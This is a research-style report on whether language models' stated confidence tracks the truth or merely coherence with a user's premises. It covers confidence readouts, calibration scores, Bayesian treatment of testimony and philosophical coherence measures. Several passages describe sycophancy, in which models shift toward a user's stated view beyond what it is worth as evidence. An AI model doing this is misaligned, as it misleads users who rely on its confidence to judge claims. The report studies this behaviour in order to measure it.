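# Do Language Models' Confidence Estimates Track Coherence with the User's Premises or Truth?

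## What a language model's confidence is and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (usually a word or part of one) and choosing one. It will also give a probability for a claim if a user asks how likely the claim is. Suppose a user writes that a herbal extract halved the length of colds in a clinical trial and that three colleagues who took it were back at work in two days, then asks how likely it is that the extract shortens colds. The model answers that the probability is about 85%.

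That figure may be a fair estimate. If the trial took place and the researchers ran it properly, the extract probably works. But the only evidence of the trial may be the user's message. The user may have misremembered it or read about it on the bottle, and in that case 85% describes how well the conclusion fits the story and is a poor estimate of the chance that the extract works on colds. The question in this report is whether a language model's confidence follows coherence with the user's premises or truth. The *claim*, written H, is the statement whose probability the user wants. A *premise*, written E, is any statement in the prompt, from the user or from a document, that bears on the claim.

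To test whether a model's confidence tracks truth or coherence with the user's premises, we first need a way to get a confidence number from the model and a way to score it. Both are easiest to understand on plain questions, where the prompt supplies no premises.

### Four ways to read confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The number the model writes in its reply is called *verbalized confidence*. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess. This method needs only one reply and works with any model that produces text, but it depends on how the request is worded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that when the prompt was paraphrased, under 5% of replies from the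 small model Mistral-7B-Instruct contained a readable confidence figure on three of five datasets.

Another method uses the probabilities the model computes for each token instead of a written number. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. These methods require access to the probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT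 is the only leading family that has kept returning them over several releases.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens depends partly on wording. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Anthropic's paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced P(True) to avoid this problem. The model first proposes an answer. In a second prompt, the researcher gives the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". P(True) requires this extra step and the same access to token probabilities. Both P(True) and the probability of the answer's own tokens count as *token-probability confidence*.

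Finally, a researcher can ask the model the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and use the share of replies that agree as the confidence estimate. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but ten samples take ten times as much computation as one, and the researcher has to decide when two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice letters but harder for computer programs, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, measured how much text the ten programs had in common. A variant called semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

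The four measures need not give the same number. Agreement across samples measures stability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten gets the highest possible score. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. All ten were right on 48.2% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36.5%, so the number of correct answers varied widely between questions. The model's verbalized confidence hardly varied. On 1,000 other trivia questions, it was close to the maximum for 97.7% of the answers, of which 57.2% were correct.

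A single readout can give different confidence values for the same answer, depending on whose turn the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models a question and a candidate answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True) and 18 with a stated percentage. This difference affects comparisons between a model's confidence in its own answer and its confidence in a user's claim.

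*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the view that a stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Whether anything inside the model ties the stated number to accuracy is an empirical question that a later section addresses. The discussion below treats the numbers as outputs of a given prompt and readout, and doesn't assume that they are beliefs. They can be scored without that assumption, just as a weather program's forecasts can be checked for calibration without assuming the program has beliefs.

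### Calibration and the scores

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so you can't use it to tell which answers in the set are correct.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the departure from calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

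ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b holds n_b of the N answers. Take 100 answers. The model gives 50 of them with confidence 0.9, and 35 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 with confidence 0.6, and 30 are correct. Accuracy in the upper group is 35/50 = 0.70, a gap of 0.20. In the lower group it is 30/50 = 0.60, and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

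ECE has known defects. It changes with the number of groups and where their borders lie. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can easily get a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 65 out of 100 answers right. If it had given all 100 a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would have been zero, but a user couldn't have told from the confidence which answers were right.

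A good *Brier score* is harder to get in this way. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The example scores 0.245. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7, the upper group's actual accuracy, lowers the score to 0.225, while reporting 0.65 for every answer gives 0.2275. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest reports get the best expected score. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest at p = q. Other proper scoring rules penalize confident errors much more heavily. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a logarithmic rule to give models feedback. On a four-option question, a report of 90%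 earned 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong, while a report of 99% earned 60 or lost 187.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so the example scores 0.55 both before and after the correction from 0.9 to 0.7. A model can therefore rank its answers well even when its confidence values are far too high.

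All of these scores compare a model's confidence with whether its answer is correct, and none of them takes the premises into account. If every premise in a test is true, a model whose confidence merely follows the premises may score very well. Only a test with false or misleading premises would reveal that its confidence doesn't track the truth.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers themselves publish little on this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model releases, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. The record comes mostly from outside researchers. Zhang and colleagues compared several readouts on the same questions, from the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro:

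| Readout | Gemini 2.5 Flash (AUROC / ECE) | Qwen3.5-397B (AUROC / ECE) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (AUROC / ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.814 / 0.087 | 0.851 / 0.025 |
| P(True) | 0.697 / 0.201 | 0.705 / 0.124 | no token probabilities |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.810 / 0.075 | 0.786 / 0.092 | 0.749 / 0.090 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 / 0.072 | 0.776 / 0.092 | 0.735 / 0.091 |

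Sampling is the best readout for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for the other two models the stated percentage works better and takes less compute. On the very hard reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the ECE of stated percentages rose to 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a more extreme case. Where Gemma 3 4B got 16% of the answers right, its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.497 and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.783 on the same items. On easier material, the gap between these two readouts was usually small, and either one could have the lower ECE.

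Some miscalibration comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer-token probabilities before and after this training. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the six raw models and between 0.11 and 0.42 for their assistant versions in the usual chat format, although the assistant versions answered more questions correctly.

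The best recent models do well on some tests. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, while guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, came last with 0.367. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, did less well on medical questions. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that it had an ECE of 0.146 on the MetaMedQA benchmark, and that only 41% of the answers it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct.

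Good calibration on one task does not guarantee good calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models tested in June 2026 overstated their accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. That match is weaker than calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Its average forecast over 87 problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 for every problem. The forecasts were therefore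 useless as probabilities, but their AUROC of 0.714 means they were of some use for choosing which problem to try.

That result should be partly discounted, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those with a forecast of at least 0.5, which favours overestimates. A similar caution applies to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark that includes only questions several leading models had failed to answer correctly. By August 2025 the most accurate model on its leaderboard got 25% right with a calibration error of 50 points (a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging), and most others had errors of 70 or above. Overconfidence also appears in tests that don't select for it so directly. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and forecast their own success before starting. Every model was overconfident, by 13 points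 for the best and 41 for the worst.

Verbalized confidence scores also cluster near the top of the scale, which matters for any experiment with premises. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected stated confidence from six models on three question sets and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top, which suggests that the models tend to produce certain numerals regardless of what the scale means. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better.

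Crowding near the top of the scale also hides differences in accuracy between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98 on a chart-reading quiz, but their accuracies were 97% and 84%. Changing the prompt can reduce the crowding. Hsiao, who had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, warned Claude Sonnet 4.5 about past overconfidence and asked it to reason first. Its confidence scores spread out, and the calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. With an ordinary prompt, though, a claim already rated 95 has almost no room to rise when a user adds a supporting premise. If the rating doesn't change, an experimenter can't tell whether the model ignored the premise or the rating was already too close to the maximum to rise.

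## Three probabilities a model could be reporting

When the user asks how likely the herbal extract is to work, the model gives one number, which could be any of three probabilities. Let H be the claim that the extract shortens colds, and E the premise that researchers ran a sound trial and found a large benefit.

P(H) is the probability of the claim without the premise. It depends on general knowledge, such as how often herbal remedies turn out to work against colds.

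P(H | E) is the probability of the claim if the premise is true. It measures the *support* that the premise gives the claim, and it can be high even if no trial took place. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, builds on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's proposal to judge this probability by supposing that E is true and asking how probable H would then be. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) applied this to language models, with prompts such as "Suppose Mark is wearing socks" and an outcome to judge, such as "His TV will be working".

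P(H | A) is the probability of the claim H given A, the event that the user asserted E. It depends on *source reliability*, which is how much more likely a source is to assert a statement when the statement is true than when it is false.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before the user writes anything, the probability that such a trial exists is P(E) = 0.1. The probability that the extract works is P(H | E) = 0.95 if the trial exists and P(H | not E) = 0.05 if it doesn't. The user would assert E with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Once we know whether the trial exists, the user's assertion is no further evidence about whether the extract works.

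Without the premise, the probability of the claim is an average over the two possibilities:

P(H) = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

P(H | E) is 0.95 by assumption. For P(H | A), start with the probability that the user makes the assertion at all, then use Bayes' rule to find how probable E is after it:

P(A) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

P(E | A) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

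P(H | A) = 0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.33

The user's word makes the trial three times as probable as before, but there is still probably no such trial.

| Prompt | Probability it calls for | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is H true?", with no premise | P(H) | 0.14 |
| "Suppose E. How likely is H?" | P(H \| E) | 0.95 |
| "E is the case. Is H true?" | P(H \| A) | 0.33 |

The right answer to "Is H true?" therefore depends on what came before it. If the user only supposed E and then asks whether the extract really works, the answer goes back to 0.14, because supposing something is not evidence for it.

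Prompts don't always show whether the user is stipulating a premise or believes it. In a school problem that begins "A train travels at 60 km/h", the author stipulates the speed, and the student has no reason to doubt it. A user who asks for a leaflet based on a dubious health claim may also be stipulating the claim, or may sincerely believe it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) dealt with this by scoring only instructions where two judge models rated it at least 90% certain that the truth mattered, for example because the user's own goals depended on it.

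### What the user's word is worth

The user in the example is four times as likely to assert E when it is true as when it is false (0.8 against 0.2). Changing that ratio changes P(H | A) and leaves P(H) and P(H | E) where they were:

| Reliability ratio | P(E \| A) | P(H \| A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 153 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

When the ratio is 1, the assertion provides no evidence and the answer equals P(H). If the ratio is below 1, the user is more likely to assert falsehoods than truths, so the assertion should lower the model's confidence. An answer of 0.90 would be right only if the user were 153 times as likely to mention a real trial as an imaginary one.

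In practice, nobody gives the language model this ratio. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares models in which a listener revises belief in the statement and trust in the speaker together. In one of them, which Bovens and Hartmann proposed in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. The worked example fits that model if the user has a 0.6 chance of being reliable and otherwise decides by coin toss whether to assert E. The user then asserts a true E with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. After the assertion, the user is reliable with probability (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.26 = 0.23. So when the user asserts an implausible E, belief in E should rise from 0.10 to 0.31 and trust in the user should fall from 0.60 to 0.23. If the user then says something on an unrelated subject, it should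 count at a ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.

Users also pass on what others have said. Suppose a newspaper would report the trial with probability 0.8 if it existed and 0.2 if it didn't. Suppose also that the user would tell the model of such a report with probability 0.8 if the newspaper had printed it and 0.2 if it hadn't. The model then hears of the trial with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it exists and 0.32 if it doesn't. The ratio is only about 2.1, and the right answer drops from 0.33 to 0.22. This matters for how researchers phrase their prompts. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) told models that a named news site had given some answer and asked what they thought now. Because a model could take this as hearsay from the user, the paper repeated the test on two models with wording that presented the attribution as verified,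 and got similar results.

Even if the user is always accurate, conditioning on being told E can give a different probability from conditioning on E. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a conditions only on the fact that b will die, his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have fallen by the same amount if the jailer had named c, so a could have lowered his estimate without asking. The calculation is wrong because it ignores how the jailer chooses whom to name. If he tosses a coin whenever both b and c are to die, a's chance of execution stays at 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern show that conditioning only on the stated fact is right only if the speaker was equally likely to state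 it in every situation in which it is true.

The three colleagues who were back at work in two days raise the same problem. If the user would have left out any colleague who stayed ill, the three recoveries are weaker evidence than three cases picked at random, even though everything the user said is true. The assumption that the assertion bears on H only through E then fails, so even a model that can verify each premise shouldn't simply report P(H | E).

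### The thesis and the opposing view

The thesis under test is that a model's reported confidence stays near P(H | E) even when the question calls for P(H) or P(H | A). In the worked example, such a model would report about 0.95 to a user who has only asserted E. A rise from 0.14 to 0.33 would not support the thesis, because the user's assertion is relevant information and a model that stayed at 0.14 would be ignoring it.

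On the opposing view, a model whose confidence moves with the premises is updating properly on testimony. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) supply much of the case for this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They treat deference to the user as one instance of a general process by which models revise their answers in response to information in the prompt. In their experiments, models also followed experts and reference works, and did so more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. They accept that some revisions are improper. *Sycophancy* is moving towards a user's view by more than the view is worth as evidence, and they explain it as a useful process giving one input too much weight. They also argue that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available when the model answers, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard,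 a model that moves to 0.33 on a false premise has made no mistake.

If a model's confidence follows P(H | E), it should be the same whether the user supposes E or asserts it, however plausible E is and however reliable its source. A model that updates properly will instead report 0.95 only when the user supposes E. When the user asserts E, the model's confidence will be lower for less reliable sources, and a source that does no better than chance will leave that confidence where it was without the premise.

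For some questions, Bayes' rule also fixes the size of the change. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, consider a four-option question with a hint from a source that names the correct option with probability r and each wrong option with probability (1 − r)/3. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of the named option by 3r / (1 − r), whatever the odds were before. This factor is 57 at r = 0.95. It is 1 at r = 0.25, so the hint should change nothing, and below that the odds should fall. In the two small models they tested, the hinted option gained on average even at a stated accuracy of zero, which violates Bayes' rule.

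Most prompts don't state how accurate the user is, which makes the opposing view hard to refute. In the worked example, a report of 0.60 would be right for a user with a reliability ratio of about 14, so a defender of the model can simply assume that ratio. Shapira and colleagues concede that the quantities Bayes' rule needs are usually unknown in conversation, and they don't try to settle how much weight a user's word deserves. An experiment has to control that weight to decide between the views.

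### A test that separates them

The test pairs both true and false premises with claims they support and claims they don't. The experimenter presents each premise as a user's assertion, asks the model for its confidence in each claim, and also asks about the same claims without any premise. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used a similar design to study a related question. Its 1,280 syllogisms were either valid or invalid and had conclusions that were either true ("Some dogs are canines") or false ("Some dogs are cats"), so a model that judged validity by the truth of the conclusion would accept invalid syllogisms with true conclusions and reject valid ones with false conclusions.

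To see what each view predicts, suppose the model, asked beforehand, gives each true premise a probability of 0.9 and each false one 0.1, and the user's reliability ratio is 4. For supported claims, P(H | E) is 0.95 and P(H | not E) is 0.05, as before. The premises have no bearing on the unsupported claims, which have a baseline of 0.50.

| Premise | Claim | No-premise baseline | If confidence follows P(H \| E) | If the model updates properly |
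|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supported | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| False | Supported | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| True | Unsupported | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False | Unsupported | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the premise supports the claim, the predictions differ by 0.62 if the premise is false but by only 0.02 if it is true. A difference of 0.02 is too small to detect when models use so few distinct confidence values.

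The unsupported claims show how much confidence changes for reasons other than support. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions with evidence that belonged to other questions. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, although irrelevant text should have made no difference. Confidence may also rise just because the claim appears in the prompt, which is called *suggestibility*. To rule that out, the baseline prompt has to state the claim in the same words as the prompt with the premise.

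Kim and colleagues ran an experiment close to the crossed test, comparing questions with no evidence, correct evidence, irrelevant evidence and evidence in which every sentence conflicted with the original. But they write P(H | E) for the model's confidence after it has read a passage, which treats reading the passage as learning that it is true. They also measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change between conditions. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 0.74 without evidence and 0.93 with the conflicting version, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. If the model switched to the answer that the false evidence supported, the two averages describe confidence in different claims. The crossed test avoids this problem by asking about a fixed claim.

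A model can respond to a false premise as false only if it has some reason to doubt it. If a user invents a trial that looks just like a real one, P(E) will be the same for both, and neither view predicts a difference. The experimenter should therefore ask the model for P(E) in a separate prompt and check that it is lower for the false premises. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) similarly recommends that scientists working with models estimate confidence in the current answer separately from the credibility of the incoming evidence.

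The experimenter also has to control the user's reliability, for example by stating a track record. The prompt in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) contains a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of whether a river would reach some level. One villager was right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times out of 20. The model then rates claims about the causes of events, each endorsed by the better forecaster, the worse one or nobody. Ten out of 20 is chance for a forecast with two outcomes, so the worse forecaster's endorsement should leave the model as confident as it would be with no endorsement. The better forecaster's record would give a likelihood ratio of 9 for river levels (0.9 against 0.1, if he errs equally often in both directions), but how far that carries over to other subjects is a matter of judgment.

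Botas and colleagues instead tried to ensure that the user's opinion gave the model no evidence. They chose propositions on which users were very unlikely to know anything the model didn't, wrote prompts that expressed an attitude without giving reasons, and dropped any prompt in which either of two judge models found new evidence. The proper update is then close to zero, so any movement towards the user's opinion counts as sycophancy. This avoids guessing a reliability ratio, but it leaves out users like the one with the extract, whose message may contain real information.

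A check on the model's internal consistency can't replace the crossed test. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for P(H), for the probability of the evidence if H is true and if H is false, and for P(H | E), then used Bayes' rule to compute the last figure from the others. The method doesn't require known correct answers, so it works even for moral judgments. But it takes E as given, so it can't show whether the model should have accepted that premise. In the worked example, a consistent model would put the probability of E at 0.679 if H is true and 0.0058 if H is false. With P(H) = 0.14, Bayes' rule gives 0.95, so a model that reports 0.95 has no error by this measure.

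Finally, the baseline confidence must be far enough from 0% and 100% that it can rise or fall. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) discusses getting fewer estimates near those extremes by asking the model for several candidate answers at once, with a probability for each.

### Why an ordinary calibration test can miss the problem

A model whose confidence tracks coherence with the user's premises can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it says 0.9 for every claim that the premises support. Its expected calibration error is zero on a test set where 90% of those claims are true, but 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on one where 30% are true. The sets differ in how often the premises are true, not in how the model behaves or how well the premises support the claims.

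In the worked example, if a share t of the premises is true, the share of supported claims that are true is 0.95t + 0.05(1 − t), or 0.05 + 0.9t. This is 90% when about 94% of the premises are true, and 30% when about 28% are. On a benchmark where 95% of the premises are true, the model's calibration error is only 0.005. But on the claims with false premises, its confidence is 0.9 although only 5% of those claims are true, a gap of 0.85.

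*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated on a whole set of questions but completely uncalibrated on part of it. The proof uses the questions that the model answered wrongly, where accuracy is zero and any confidence above zero is an error. This subset is a harsh test, because nobody can identify those questions in advance and even an ideal forecaster would fail on them. Questions with false premises are a fairer subset, because an experimenter can choose them before the model answers, and a user with a mistaken belief may supply such premises in every conversation on the subject.

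The share of true premises can also make a cautious model look badly calibrated. Merdes and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that what people say is more often true than not, since communication would otherwise hardly be worthwhile. If a model gave 0.33 to every supported claim on the set where 90% were true, its calibration error would be 0.57, almost as bad as the confident model's 0.6 on the other set. Researchers therefore need to compute the error separately for true and false premises. They can also compute AUROC among supported claims. A model that gives all of these claims 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, no matter how many of the premises are true. To do better, it has to give higher confidence to the claims whose premises are more likely to be true.

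## How coherence is measured

Support, P(H | E), relates one claim to one premise. But the user with the herbal extract supplied two premises, the trial and the three recovered colleagues, and the message is persuasive partly because these premises fit both the claim and each other. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for measuring how well a set of statements fits together, but they give conflicting results even on simple cases. Anyone testing whether a model's confidence tracks coherence therefore has to choose between them.

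### Four things called coherence

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) describe two kinds of coherence. One is how well the statements in a set fit together. The other is how well a new statement, I, fits a body of background beliefs, K, and they measure it by P(I | K). If the new statement is the claim H, this formula gives P(H) when K contains only general knowledge and P(H | E) when K also contains the user's premise, E. Support is therefore a case of fit with background beliefs. The measures below are for fit within a set, where the claim and the premises count equally.

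Statisticians also call probabilities coherent when they obey the laws of probability, such as the rule that P(H) and P(not H) add up to 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses this sense in its "Bayesian Coherence Coefficient", which measures how closely a model's belief updates follow Bayes' theorem. *Probabilistic consistency* is a clearer name for this property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires a method for measuring a model's beliefs to give the same result when the researcher rephrases the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, a measure of fit starts from probabilities that already obey the laws and uses them to calculate how far the statements agree or support each other. A person can have consistent probabilities for two statements that contradict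 each other.

Finally, coherence can mean readable, connected prose. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) used a model to score answers for this from 0 to 100, instructing it to ignore factual accuracy and agreement with the user. A clear, well-organized answer could therefore score 100 even if it rejected everything the user had said.

### Lewis's congruence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave an early probabilistic definition of coherence in 1946. He called a set of statements *congruent* if each becomes more probable when you assume all the others. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these statements follows from the other two, but each is more likely if the other two are true.

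Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, rejects the definition, partly because it doesn't allow for degrees of coherence and partly because of a counterexample he and Bovens published earlier. In the counterexample, a murder has happened in a town where all students and only students like to party, and all octogenarians and only octogenarians like to watch birds. The set contains four statements about the suspect: he is a student, he likes to party, he is an octogenarian, and he likes to watch birds.

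Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be any of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are students, 100 are octogenarians and one is both. The probability that he is a student is 0.1, but it rises to 1 given the other three statements, because everyone who likes to party is a student. The same is true of each of the other statements, so the set is congruent. Yet the two halves of the story conflict, since learning that the suspect is a student lowers the probability that he is an octogenarian from 0.1 to 0.01. Lewis's definition misses this conflict because it compares each statement only with all the others together, and the others always include one that guarantees the statement is true.

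### The main measures

Olsson points out that the four statements are very unlikely to be true together. In the numerical version, their joint probability is 0.001. That suggests using joint probability itself as the measure of coherence:

Joint probability = P(A and B)

But this measure depends on how likely the statements are as well as on how well they fit. Two witnesses who both accuse Steve get a low score if Steve is an unlikely culprit, even though they agree completely. In 2002 Olsson and David Glass independently proposed dividing by the probability that at least one of the statements is true:

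Overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Overlap is 0 if the statements can't both be true and 1 if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Tomoji Shogenji had suggested a different divisor in 1999, the joint probability that the statements would have if they were independent:

Shogenji's ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = P(A | B) / P(A)

A ratio of 1 means that neither statement affects the probability of the other. A ratio above 1 means that each makes the other more probable, and a ratio below 1 means that each makes the other less probable.

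Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, also treats coherence as mutual support, but it measures the support that B gives A by comparing how probable B is when A is true and when A is false:

F(A, B) = (P(B | A) − P(B | not A)) / (P(B | A) + P(B | not A))

This runs from −1 to 1, and the coherence of the pair is the average of F(A, B) and F(B, A). Douven and Meijs (2007), in *Measuring coherence*, compared several measures built on mutual support and chose one of them. For two statements, it is the average amount by which each raises the other's probability:

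Douven and Meijs's measure = ½ × [(P(A | B) − P(A)) + (P(B | A) − P(B))]

Zero is the neutral point for both of these measures, but overlap has none. Two independent statements have an overlap of 0.81/0.99 = 0.82 if each has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01/0.19 = 0.05 if each has a probability of 0.1.

### Ten suspects

Olsson compares joint probability, overlap and Shogenji's ratio using an example about witnesses to a robbery. The two mutual-support measures came later, but they apply to the same example. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, including Steve, Martin, David, John and James. In one pair of reports, both witnesses say that Steve did it. In another, both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. In a third, one witness says that it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says that it was Steve, John or James.

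For the mixed pair, each report has a probability of 0.3. Only Steve is on both lists, so the joint probability is 0.1. Together, the lists name five men, so the probability that at least one report is true is 0.5. Overlap is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and Shogenji's ratio is 0.1/0.09 = 1.11. If one report is true, the other has a probability of 1/3, and if it is false, the other has a probability of 2/7. Fitelson's measure is therefore 1/13, or 0.08, and Douven and Meijs's is 1/3 − 0.3 = 0.03.

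| Reports | Joint probability | Overlap | Shogenji | Fitelson | Douven and Meijs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve" twice | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" twice | 0.30 | 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Joint probability gives the mixed pair the same score as two accusations of Steve, which is reason enough to reject it as a measure of fit. All the other measures rank the mixed pair last, but their scores differ for witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Overlap and Fitelson's measure give any complete agreement the maximum score, while Shogenji's ratio and Douven and Meijs's measure score agreement on one man higher than agreement on three. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far the statements agree and that Shogenji's ratio measures how striking the agreement is.

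The hypothesis that confidence tracks coherence therefore depends on how coherence is measured. Suppose two witnesses tell the same story, and a model is more confident in the story when it is detailed than when it is vague. The model's confidence rises with Shogenji's ratio, but the overlap is 1 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

The measures can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) describe two parties, each with one report that Mr A attended and another that Ms B did. At the first party, A is very likely to go, and B, who avoids him, is less likely to go if he does: P(A) = 0.9, P(B | A) = 0.6 and P(B | not A) = 0.9. At the second, both are unlikely to go, but B enjoys A's company: P(A) = 0.1, P(B | A) = 0.5 and P(B | not A) = 0.1. Overlap is 0.55 for the first party and 0.26 for the second, while Shogenji's ratio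 is 0.95 for the first and 3.57 for the second. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better when B likes A, so they count overlap's ranking against it.

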